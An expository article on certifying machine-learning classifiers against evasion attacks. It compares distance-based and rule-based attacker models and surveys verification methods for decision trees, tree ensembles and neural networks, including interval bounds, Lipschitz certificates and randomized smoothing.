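# Distance-based and rule-based attacker models in certifying machine learning against evasion

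## Evasion attacks, attack sets and certificates

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail. Machine learning builds classifiers from labelled examples, and they are often easy to fool. An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time so that the classifier gives a wrong answer, without altering the training data or the model. A certificate is a proof that no attack in a stated set can succeed. Researchers define this set in two ways. Distance-based attacker models include every input within a given distance of the original. Rule-based attacker models specify the changes an attacker could plausibly make, often with a score for the effort each takes, and include every input those changes can produce.

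Evasion attacks predate deep learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates early instances to 1988 and demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. It still considers designing models that resist evasion without losing accuracy an open problem.

Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2020), in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, give the example of a credit company that lets a model decide who qualifies for a loan. A customer who guesses that the model favours unmarried people can misstate her marital status and get a loan she should not have. She changes only one field, but changes it completely. She may be unable to falsify other fields because the lender checks them.

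Attacks on images usually make only small changes to the input. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and a classifier labelled the result a gibbon. The altered picture, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), looks unchanged to a viewer. Current systems are still vulnerable. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues misled ten frontier multimodal models with slightly altered images, with an average success rate of 77.1%.

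What an attacker can change depends on the application. Someone attacking an image classifier may change every pixel slightly, while a loan applicant may lie in a few fields and change each by a large amount. Distance between two images is a reasonable approximation of what a viewer would notice, but the distance between "married" and "unmarried" depends on how the programmer encoded them. The definition of an attack also does not require the change to be small. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) calls the belief that adversarial examples must be imperceptible a common misunderstanding. Even attackers who work on images do not always use faint patterns. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers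 had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

### The attack set and the loss under attack

A classifier f typically maps a feature vector x = (x₁, …, x_d), which lists d numerical measurements of one input, to a class label. A function A represents the attacker. It maps each vector x to the attack set A(x), which contains every vector the attacker could submit in place of x. The set always includes x itself, since the attacker may do nothing. For a distance-based attacker, A(x) contains every vector within a fixed distance of x, measured by a norm. For a rule-based attacker, A(x) contains every vector reachable from x by applying a list of rewriting rules without exceeding a budget.

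The usual way to grade a classifier is to run it on a test set D of labelled inputs it has not seen and count the mistakes. Grading it under attack means replacing each test input with its most damaging permitted variant and keeping the true label. If A(D) stands for all the test sets that the attacker could produce in this way, and L for the ordinary loss, then the loss under attack is

L^A(f, D) = max { L(f, D′) : D′ ∈ A(D) }.

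Because the attacker picks a variant for each input separately, the formula for the plain error rate reduces to the share of test inputs (x, y) for which A(x) contains at least one x′ with f(x′) ≠ y. Inputs that the classifier already gets wrong also count, so the loss under attack can never fall below the ordinary loss. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) uses the loss under attack as a training target, growing decision trees to minimise it instead of the loss on clean data.

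Checking every variant in an attack set is usually infeasible. If the attacker can flip K binary features, each input has 2^K variants, and a test set of n inputs requires n · 2^K predictions. Thirty such features give over a billion variants per input, and fifty over a quadrillion. A single feature that can take any value in an interval makes the attack set infinite. Choosing carefully which variants to try can make somewhat larger attack sets manageable, but evaluating a realistic attacker generally requires a method that reasons about many variants at once.

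### Decision trees and tree ensembles

Researchers have often used decision trees to compare the two attacker models, partly because trees do well on tabular records such as loan applications, where distance is least convincing as a measure of what an attacker can do. Trees are also simple enough that researchers can sometimes compute the exact loss under attack and compare an approximate method's result with it.

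Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold and sends the input left if the value is at or below it, and right otherwise. The leaf at the end of the path gives the label. Calzavara and colleagues give an example with the input (6, 8). The first node tests whether the second feature is at most 10, and 8 passes. The next tests whether the first feature is at most 5, and 6 fails, so the input reaches a leaf labelled −1, the correct class. An attacker who can change the 6 to a 5 sends it to the neighbouring leaf, labelled +1. Two vectors that fall on the same side of every threshold get the same label, so an infinite attack set reduces to a finite number of cases, though that number can still be enormous.

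A tree ensemble combines many trees. A random forest trains them independently and combines their votes, while gradient boosting adds them one at a time to reduce the loss. Ensembles predict better than single trees but are harder to analyse, because an attacker can succeed by flipping enough of the trees, whichever ones they are. They remain widely used, and *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, describes them as the strongest and most common choice for tabular features of network traffic.

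### What a certificate proves

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness for neural networks, defines a verification procedure as one that answers "not verified" whenever the attack set contains an input that the classifier gets wrong. A deterministic procedure always meets this condition, and a probabilistic one meets it with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. This property, called soundness, makes a "verified" answer a certificate. The procedure may also answer "not verified" when no attack exists, because its analysis is too coarse to rule one out. A procedure that answers "not verified" only when an attack exists is called complete, and one that is both sound and complete gives the exact answer.

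Their survey also casts verification as an optimisation problem, which helps to distinguish exact methods, sound approximate methods and attack searches. Suppose the classifier gives every class a score and predicts the class with the highest. For an input x with true class y, let m(x) be the smallest lead that y has over its nearest rival anywhere in A(x). If m(x) is positive, no attack in the set works. An exact method finds m(x), or at least its sign. A sound approximate method computes a lower bound on m(x) and certifies x if that bound is positive. An attack search tries particular members of A(x), so the smallest lead it finds is an upper bound on m(x). If that lead is negative, the search has found a successful attack. If it is positive, the result is inconclusive, because the search may have missed one.

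Sound approximate methods usually rely on over-approximation, which means analysing a larger, simpler set that contains A(x). For example, if an attacker can lower one feature by 1 or raise another by 1, but not both, an analysis that records only the range of each feature will also consider the vector with both changes. If the classifier fails only on that vector, the analysis raises a false alarm. It cannot miss a real attack, because the larger set contains the true one. Evaluators accept some false alarms because exact analysis can take too long. Li and colleagues note that exact verification of neural networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids very long running times in the worst case.

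A failed search for evasions proves little, as Zaro's results for a small neural network that detects malicious traffic show. Zaro let every attack change the same features within the same limits. At the largest of those limits, the network still caught 96.7% of malicious flows under random changes, 75.8% under an attack computed on a different model and transferred to this one, and 18.7% under a search that queried the network itself. Testing only random changes would have made the network look robust. Researchers have repeatedly mistaken the failure of weak attacks for robustness. NIST recounts how Carlini and Wagner got past ten published methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and how Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen published defences, by designing attacks for the specific defence.

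Any classifier and attack set therefore have four error rates, each at least as large as the one before: the ordinary error, the error found by attacking, the true loss under attack, and the certified error, which counts every input without a certificate as an error. Calzavara and colleagues measured three of the four on a dataset of wines. They trained a tree to predict whether a wine has a quality score of at least 6, and let the attacker make small changes to measurements such as alcohol and residual sugar. With the largest attack budget they tried, the ordinary error was 0.24, the true loss under attack 0.38 and the certified error 0.40. An attack search on the same tree would have found an error rate between 0.24 and 0.38, depending on how effective the search was. The certified error exceeded the true loss by about two wines in a hundred, a gap they could measure only because the case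 was small enough to solve exactly.

Exact methods can also run out of time and give a range instead of an exact result. Zaro used a solver to try to either find an evasion for each flow or prove that none exists. For a random forest under the largest permitted changes, the detection rate was between 98.8% and 99.3%, because the solver left some flows undecided.

An evaluator who knows the true labels of a test set can certify that a prediction stays correct, but in deployment the label is unknown and a certificate proves only that the prediction stays the same. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an input an attacker has already altered can carry a valid certificate. A classifier that gives every input the same label is useless, yet all of its predictions can be certified. In the loan case, if the form already contains the lie, a certificate for that form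 shows only that the wrong decision is stable.

### Real objects and feature vectors

The attacker described so far edits vectors, whereas real attackers edit objects such as loan forms, files and network traffic. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the space of real objects the problem space and the space of vectors the feature space. A feature mapping φ turns each object z into its vector φ(z). For example, one Android malware detector uses a long vector of ones and zeros to record which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains.

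In most domains this mapping has no inverse. Different apps can share a vector, and many vectors correspond to no app. An attacker who has found a vector that fools the detector must still build a working program with that vector, and doing so changes other features. To add one call to a system function, the attacker has to supply valid parameters and import whatever the call depends on, and each addition may turn on features the attacker meant to leave at zero. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. They may help the attack or make it fail, and in software the attacker generally cannot compute them in advance. Images are the easy case because an attacker who can set each pixel freely can produce any vector of pixel values.

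Editing the feature vector of a network flow can easily produce a vector that no real flow could have. Zaro checked eight identities that relate a flow's features to one another, for example that bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration. Every unaltered test flow satisfied all eight. After the attacks, between 74% and 93% of the altered vectors broke an identity, averaged over the eight. This does not necessarily make the results wrong, because the detection rates under the strongest search did not change significantly when Zaro recomputed the dependent features after every step. But the eight identities catch only the most obvious impossibilities, and a vector that satisfies them may still describe traffic that no machine could send.

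Two theorems by Pierazzi and colleagues connect the spaces. A real attack on an object exists only if some attack on its vector satisfies the constraints that real objects impose on vectors. The converse holds if the attacker can realise every vector that those constraints allow. By the first theorem, a proof in feature space protects against real attackers as long as the set it covers includes the vector of every object they can build. An evaluator can easily violate this condition by defining A(x) as a small ball around x, because the side effects of a real edit may move the vector outside the ball. The certificate would then be valid but would not cover the attack.

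Working with real objects from the start would avoid the difficulty, but it is much slower. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, timed realistic and unrealistic attacks in three domains and found the realistic ones between 3.8 and 22,650 times slower. The largest gap was for malware, at 45.3 seconds per example against 0.002. Much of the research stays in feature space for this reason, and researchers often don't check whether their attacks are realizable, meaning that each vector corresponds to a working object.

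An evaluator can therefore judge a certificate on two criteria. The first is tightness, or how close the certified error comes to the true loss under attack for the chosen attack set A(x). The second is realism, or how well A(x) matches what a real attacker can do. A method may give the exact answer for an unrealistic set, or a loose bound for a realistic one. Distance-based and rule-based attacker models define A(x) differently, and they need to be compared on both criteria.

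## Attackers bounded by a distance, and how robustness to them is certified

The attack set of a distance-based attacker is a ball of some radius r around the input, A(x) = {z : ‖z − x‖_p ≤ r}, where p selects the way of measuring distance. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, work with the four usual choices:

- L0 counts the features that changed.
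- L1 adds up the sizes of the changes.
- L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- L∞ is the size of the largest single change.

Here are three altered versions of the vector (6, 8) and their distances from it.

| Altered vector | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 12) | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| (6, 13) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (6, 1008) | 1 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |

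Consider balls centred on (6, 8) and the vectors (6, 13), (9, 12) and (6, 1008). Of these vectors, an L2 ball of radius 5 contains the first two, an L1 ball of radius 5 contains only (6, 13), and an L∞ ball of radius 4 contains only (9, 12). An L0 ball of radius 1 contains (6, 13) and (6, 1008), because L0 counts how many features change, not how far they move. In this plane, the L∞ ball is a square, the L2 ball a disc and the L1 ball a diamond, while the L0 ball of radius 1 is two infinite lines that cross at (6, 8). For features that are always 0 or 1, L1 gives the same distance as L0, and L∞ is useless because every change has size 1, however many features it alters.

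### What the radius stands for

In work on images and sound, the radius usually represents how noticeable a change is. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, for example, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe perturbations too small to see on a display or hear through a loudspeaker. In security work, the radius can instead represent how hard the change is for the attacker to make. Kantchelian and colleagues interpret it this way, and their method accepts an L0 distance that weights each feature by how hard it is to change.

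The size of a change may not reflect how noticeable it is or how much it costs the attacker. A spammer who pastes a page of white text onto a white background changes the word counts enormously, at almost no cost, and the reader sees nothing. A loan applicant who forges a payslip to raise her stated income by 2% makes a small change that is hard to spot but expensive and risky. So a radius chosen to match how noticeable changes are may badly misstate their cost to the attacker, and vice versa.

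An evaluator can check whether any attack within a fixed radius succeeds, or look for a radius within which none does. Brau and colleagues call the first task verification and the second certification, though many authors use the words interchangeably. The results of both are usually summarized as the certified accuracy at radius r, which is one minus the certified error.

### Checking a single tree

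The inputs that reach a leaf of a decision tree form a box, because each test compares one feature with one threshold. The analysis starts at the root with a box covering the whole space. At a node that tests whether feature i is at most v, it passes the part of the box with xᵢ ≤ v to the left child and the part with xᵢ > v to the right child.

An attacker can reach a leaf if the leaf's box lies within distance r of x. This distance is computed one feature at a time. A feature already inside its interval needs no change, and any other feature moves to the nearest edge of its interval. The norm of the vector of changes is the size of the smallest attack that reaches the leaf. The tree is robust on x if it classifies x correctly and no leaf with a wrong label is within distance r.

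Suppose the earlier tree, which sent (6, 8) to a leaf labelled −1, sends every input whose second feature exceeds 10 to a leaf labelled +1. The attacker can reach a +1 leaf by lowering the first feature from 6 to 5, or by raising the second from 8 to just over 10. The smaller change has size 1 in L1, L2 and L∞, so the prediction is safe for any radius below 1 in those norms. An L0 attacker who may change one feature can change the prediction, because L0 doesn't limit the size of the change.

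This check is exact for all four norms, and it is fast. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, give a version whose running time grows linearly with the number of nodes.

### Exact answers for ensembles

Checking each tree in an ensemble separately is not enough to determine whether the ensemble is safe. Calzavara and colleagues give an example with three trees that vote and an attacker who can move one feature up or down by 2 from its value of 11. The first tree has a threshold at 10 and fails if the value drops below it. The second has a threshold at 12 and fails if the value rises above it. The third has a threshold at 17, which the attacker cannot reach. The ensemble is safe even though two of its trees are vulnerable, because no single value makes both fail. An exact analysis must therefore determine which combinations of leaves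 one input can reach at once, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that deciding whether a tree ensemble gives any input a positive score is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm works for all ensembles unless P = NP. Their proof translates 3-SAT into trees. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the problem is to find true and false values that satisfy every clause. Each clause becomes a small tree that tests its three variables. The one path on which the clause is false ends in a leaf worth minus the number of clauses, and every other leaf is worth +1. With 13 clauses, an assignment that satisfies all of them scores 13, while one that violates any clause scores at most 12 − 13 = −1. Finding an input with a positive score therefore solves the formula. The proof doesn't depend on distance,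 so changing the norm does not make the problem easier.

Worst-case hardness still leaves room for solving many practical cases, and Kantchelian and colleagues do so by writing the search for the nearest evasion as a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Good general-purpose solvers exist for it. The program has a variable p for each distinct test "feature k is below τ", equal to 1 if the altered input passes the test and 0 otherwise. It also has a variable l for each leaf, equal to 1 if the altered input ends there. The constraints make these variables describe a real input that fools the model:

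- For thresholds τ₁ < … < τ_K on the same feature, p₁ ≤ … ≤ p_K, because a value below 3 is also below 5.
- In each tree the leaf variables add up to 1.
- At the root of each tree, p equals the sum of the leaf variables on the "true" side. At lower nodes, p is at least the sum on the "true" side and at most one minus the sum on the "false" side, since the input may never pass through that node.
- If the original score is negative, the sum of each leaf's value times its variable must be at least 0.

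The distance must also be expressed linearly. The prediction changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so the smallest change that moves a feature into an interval always takes it to the nearest edge. Each feature's contribution to the distance can then take only finitely many values, which the program encodes as weights on the p variables. For L∞, the program adds one variable that bounds the change in every feature, and minimises that variable.

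A toy example from the paper has one tree and the input (0, 3). If the first feature is below 1, the score is −2, and if it is between 1 and 2, the score is +1. At 2 or above, the tree tests whether the second feature is below 1. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be 1 if the first feature is below 2, the first feature is below 1, and the second feature is below 1, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The squared L2 distance is then 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂, which is 0 for the original input, where p₀ = p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0. The smallest squared distance that gives a nonnegative score is 1, which the attacker reaches by raising the first feature to 1, so that p₀ = 1 and p₁ = p₂ = 0. The solution therefore also certifies that no attack of size below 1 exists.

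The same program can enforce some dependencies between features. For example, if K binary features encode one category, a single equation ensures that exactly one of them is 1.

Kantchelian and colleagues compared boosted trees and a random forest with several other models at telling handwritten 2s from 6s. The tree models misclassified at most 0.25% of test images, matching the neural network, but they could be fooled by smaller changes than any other kind of model. Their high accuracy on clean data was therefore not a sign of robustness.

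### Ensembles built to be checked

Another way around the hardness result is to train only ensembles that are easy to verify. Calzavara and colleagues call an ensemble "large-spread" if, whenever two different trees test the same feature, their thresholds are more than 2r apart. An attacker with radius r can move a feature only within an interval of width 2r, so the feature can cross thresholds in at most one tree. Attacks on different trees therefore never need to change the same feature, and the attacker can add them together. This rules out the conflict in the three-tree example, where one attack required a lower value and the other a higher one.

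Verification then reduces to sorting the trees by the size of the smallest attack that succeeds against each, which the leaf-box check gives. To win the vote among m trees, with m odd, the attacker must flip (m + 1)/2 of them, and the combined attack is smallest when it flips those with the smallest individual attacks. Suppose that the radius is 5 and that the smallest attacks on three trees have sizes 3, 4 and 9. The attacker must flip two trees, so they choose the first two. Under L∞ the combined attack has size max(3, 4) = 4 and succeeds. Under L2 it has size √(9 + 16) = 5, which equals the radius, so it also succeeds. Under L1 it has size 3 + 4 = 7, which exceeds the radius, so the prediction is certified. The check takes time proportional to N + m log m, where N is the total number of nodes.

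Ordinary training does not produce such ensembles. In the forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, any two trees violated the condition because they reused the same important features and often the same thresholds. Selecting a subset of a given size that meets the condition is NP-hard, so their algorithm picks trees greedily and pushes conflicting thresholds apart.

On handwritten digits, with 101 trees and an L∞ radius of 0.015, the large-spread ensemble matched the ordinary forest's accuracy of 99% and was provably robust on 94% of test images. For the ordinary forest, the verifier SILVA could only show that robustness was between 62% and 72%. It left 166 images undecided even with ten minutes for each, while the new method needed 129 seconds for the whole test set. On a malware dataset, at the same radius, the large-spread restriction lowered accuracy from 98% to 88% and raised robustness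 from 78% to 88%. A defender who mostly faces unmodified malware might reasonably prefer the ordinary forest.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to boosting, where trees add up scores instead of voting. Robustness can still be checked in polynomial time, but only under L∞. Under that norm, the attacker can change every feature by up to the full radius at once, and so can take the most damaging reachable leaf in each tree. Under L1 or L2, the changes count toward a shared limit, and those that shift the score more may also use up more of it. The attacker has to find the best combination, much like in the knapsack problem, which makes verification NP-hard again. The paper offers an algorithm for these norms that is fast in practice.

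### Bounds for neural networks

For neural networks, which have no finite list of leaves to check, an analysis can bound the outputs of each layer in turn over the whole ball. The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation. It starts from an L∞ ball, which is an interval for each input value. A layer with weights W and offsets b turns intervals with centres c and half-widths h into intervals with centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|h, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the method applies it to both ends of each interval. The intervals at the last layer give the lower bound on the true class's lead that a certificate needs.

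Interval arithmetic over-approximates because it does not track how values depend on one another. Suppose an input between 5 and 7 feeds two neurons that both copy it, and the output is the first neuron minus the second plus 1. The true output is always 1. Interval arithmetic treats the neurons as independent, so the first can be 5 while the second is 7, and it gives a range from −1 to 3. Tighter methods split the problem into cases until the bounds suffice, but they need much more computation.

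Whether such bounds succeed depends heavily on training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares two networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The L∞ radius was 2/255, which lets an attacker change each colour channel of each pixel by up to two steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. One network, trained only on attacked images, withstood a strong suite of attacks on 73% of test images, but a verifier with up to ten minutes per image certified just 1.2% of the first 500. The other, also trained on interval bounds, withstood the attacks on 71% and was certified on 64% of the same 500. The first network may well be as robust as the second, although no one can currently prove it.

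Another kind of certificate relies on a limit to how fast the network's scores can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. For L2, the guaranteed radius is the winning class's lead divided by √2·L, which takes a single run of the network to compute. This method guarantees almost nothing for ordinary networks, because their L is unknown or huge. Brau and colleagues show a standard network whose lead of 10.2 on one image vanishes within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 guaranteed a radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

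### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives certificates for any classifier, however large, using only its outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved its standard guarantee in 2019. The method adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class. The certificate applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the original classifier.

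Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that the base classifier returns the top class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an L2 radius of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the corresponding point on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

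The formula holds because moving the input a distance r changes Φ⁻¹ of any class's probability by at most r/σ, whatever the base classifier does. The change is limited because the noisy copies of the new input mostly overlap those of the old one. In the example, this value starts at 1.28 for the leading class and −1.28 for the runner-up. In the worst case, the first falls by r/0.5 while the second rises by r/0.5, and they meet at 0 when r = 0.64. More noise slows this change, which increases the radius, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p_A.

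The mathematics is exact, but nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the evaluator has to estimate it from samples. An unlucky sample could make the estimate too high, so evaluators normally replace p_A with a lower confidence bound and p_B with one minus that bound. The radius then simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹ of the lower bound, provided the bound exceeds one half. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies fall in the top class, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.56. With 90,000 of 100,000, the radius is about 0.63.

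Each certificate thus has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Across 10,000 test images, an evaluator should expect up to ten false certificates and cannot tell which they are. Sampling also limits the radius, because the bound stays slightly below 1 even if all 100,000 copies agree. With σ = 0.5, the method cannot certify a radius beyond about 1.9. Precision also takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, takes over 1,500 GPU-hours with up to 100,000 samples per image.

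The guarantee works best for L2 distance. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an L2 radius of 0.64 implies an L∞ radius of only about 3/255.

### Categorical features

Tabular data mix numbers with categories, and a single norm is a poor measure of changes to both. If each category has its own 0-or-1 feature, changing "married" to "unmarried" changes two features by 1 each. Any L∞ radius below 1 forbids this change, while a radius of 1 or more lets the attacker change every category at once. Calzavara and colleagues saw the effect in their malware and spam data, where the large-spread ensembles relied more on categorical and widely scattered features. A norm-bounded attacker can hardly change these features, and the ensembles' robustness barely depended on the norm.

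A better attack set bounds categorical and numerical features separately. The attacker may change at most k categorical features to any value (an L0 bound) and may also move the numerical features within an L2 ball. Horváth, Müller, Fischer and Vechev certified robustness to combined sets of this kind in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022). A decision stump is a tree with a single test, so each stump uses one feature, and the ensemble's score is a sum of separate contributions from each feature.

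That structure makes sampling unnecessary. When the noise on each numerical feature is independent, the contributions are independent too. A program can round them to a grid and compute the exact distribution of their sum one feature at a time. This gives p_A exactly, so the smoothing certificate becomes deterministic.

The categorical part needs no noise. For each categorical feature, the analysis finds the largest drop in score that any change of category could cause. Because contributions add, the worst attack on k features lowers the score by the sum of the k largest drops. The analysis subtracts this sum from the score, recomputes p_A, and converts the result into a radius for the numerical features. For example, if σ = 0.5 and the most damaging change to one categorical feature lowers p_A from 0.95 to 0.90, the numerical radius falls from 0.82 to 0.64. The certificate then covers any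 change to one categorical feature together with any numerical change within the smaller radius.

### Why distance became the standard, and current results

The distance model has succeeded in large part because it is convenient. A short formula defines the whole attack set, without input from, say, a fraud expert. Every method above could start from this set. The leaf-box check measures distances to it, interval propagation uses it as the first layer of intervals, and the smoothing theorem gives its radius directly. Kantchelian and colleagues note that, for a given classifier, the distance function completely specifies the evasion problem.

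A single parameter also makes results comparable. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tests at L∞ radii of 0.1 and 0.3 on handwritten digits, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, explicitly to match earlier work. De Palma could compare about ten training methods at the same radii. The drawback is that researchers may choose the radius by convention, and sometimes to suit a fragile model. Calzavara and colleagues used radii of at most 0.0006 for web spam, partly because models for that dataset would be too fragile to use against larger changes, and did not consider what a spammer could actually do.

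*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound to two billion parameters and reports the best L2 results among deterministic methods of that kind. The table lists these results alongside the leading L∞ results in De Palma's February 2026 comparison.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | 64.6% | 81.6% | De Palma |
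| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 40.4% | 54.8% | De Palma, citing SortNet (2022) |
| TinyImageNet | L∞, 1/255 | 27.9% | 43.8% | De Palma |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | L∞, 1/255 | 14.0% | 28.2% | De Palma |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 81.7% | 92.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | 55.8% | 92.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | 41.2% | 57.0% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% | Hu and colleagues |

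Hu and colleagues obtained their CIFAR-10 results with extra training images from a generative model. De Palma notes that such data can also raise SortNet's figure.

Methods that accept a probabilistic guarantee reach larger radii. With smoothing noise of 0.25 or 0.5, the usual setting for L2 certificates, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at radius 1.5. Both figures beat the paper's own baselines but are not necessarily the best published. On ImageNet, the strongest smoothing methods first clean the noisy copies with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. Carlini and colleagues had reached 71% this way at an L2 radius of 0.5 by 2022. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained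 Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that only diffusion-based methods still outperform its own, though they run 9 to 12 times slower.

Even at these small radii, certified robustness comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the network with the best certified accuracy in De Palma's comparison classifies only 55% of unaltered images correctly. The network that De Palma trained on attacked images alone classifies 78% correctly, but none of its predictions were certified.

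## Attackers defined by transformation rules and a budget

Every Lp ball is symmetric around the original input, so an attacker who may add some amount to a feature may also subtract it. Real changes are often easy in only one direction. For example, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* that a malware author can remove a digital signature from a program more easily than add one from Microsoft. In *TREANT*, Calzavara and colleagues give three reasons to stop defining attackers by distance: they wanted to model such asymmetry, categorical features, and features that the attacker cannot change. A weighted norm can fix a feature by giving it an infinite weight, but the norm is still symmetric.

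### Rewriting rules and the budget

Calzavara and colleagues define the attacker as a pair (R, K), where R is a set of rewriting rules and K is a budget. A rule has the form

feature f: [a, b] → [l, u] at cost k,

and its parts have the following meanings.

- The feature f is the one that the rule changes.
- The interval [a, b] is the precondition. The attacker may use the rule only while the value of f lies in this interval.
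- The interval [l, u] is the permitted change. The attacker may add any number in it to the value of f.
- The cost k is what the attacker pays each time they use the rule.

The attacker can apply the rules in any order and more than once, as long as the total cost does not exceed the budget K. The attack set A(x) contains every vector that such a sequence of rules can produce from x, including x itself.

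This format meets all three needs. A rule whose permitted change is [0, 1] can raise a feature but never lower it. A feature without a rule stays fixed. The TREANT software also supports categorical features, for which a rule can replace one category with another.

In their paper on certifying trees, Calzavara and colleagues apply two rules to the vector (6, 8), with a budget of 10:

- r₁ lowers the first feature by up to 1 at cost 5, if its value is between 0 and 10.
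- r₂ raises the second feature by up to 1 at cost 4, if its value is between 5 and 10.

If the attacker uses r₁ n₁ times and r₂ n₂ times, the budget requires 5n₁ + 4n₂ ≤ 10. Six combinations satisfy this.

| Uses of r₁ | Uses of r₂ | Cost | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 to 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 to 6 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 to 9 |
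| 0 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 8 to 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 5 to 6 | 8 to 9 |

The earlier example tree correctly labels (6, 8) as −1 but labels (5, 8) as +1, so one use of r₁ is enough to cause a misclassification. Raising the second feature above 10 would take three uses of r₂ and cost 12, which exceeds the attacker's budget. The minimum cost of a successful attack is 5, so the prediction is safe for any budget below 5.

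The cost depends on how many times the attacker uses a rule, not on how far the feature moves. Lowering the first feature by 0.1 costs 5, the same as lowering it by 1.

Preconditions apply to the feature's current value, so a smaller first step can take the attacker further than a larger one. Suppose the second feature starts at 9.5. An attacker who adds 1 reaches 10.5, where the precondition of r₂ fails, and has to stop. If the attacker instead adds 0.5 to reach 10, r₂ still applies, and adding 1 more brings the value to 11. An analysis that always took the largest step would miss every value above 10.5.

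### Writing plausible rules

Calzavara and colleagues also wrote rules for a set of US census records, from which a tree predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Two of the four rules are:

- If the number of weekly working hours is between 0 and 40, the person can raise it by 1 at cost 10.
- If the capital gain is between 0 and 100,000, the person can raise it by 200 at cost 5.

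With a budget of 80, the largest tested, someone who works 36 hours can use 50 units to claim 41 hours and the other 30 to claim $1,200 in invented capital gains. The precondition fails once the hours exceed 40, so this person cannot claim more than 41, and someone who already works more than 40 cannot change that field.

TREANT uses different rules for census records. A person can report up to 4 extra hours of work at cost 100 or up to $2,000 more in capital gains at cost 50, and a divorced person can claim never to have married at cost 1. If the attacker takes the largest steps, an extra hour uses as much of the budget as $1,000 of capital gains under these rules, and as much as $400 under the others. Neither ratio is based on evidence about how people lie on forms. The researchers chose the preconditions and step sizes by looking at how values were distributed in the data, and they designed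 the attackers mainly to test their software. The format can express detailed knowledge about attackers, but whoever writes the rules has to supply that knowledge.

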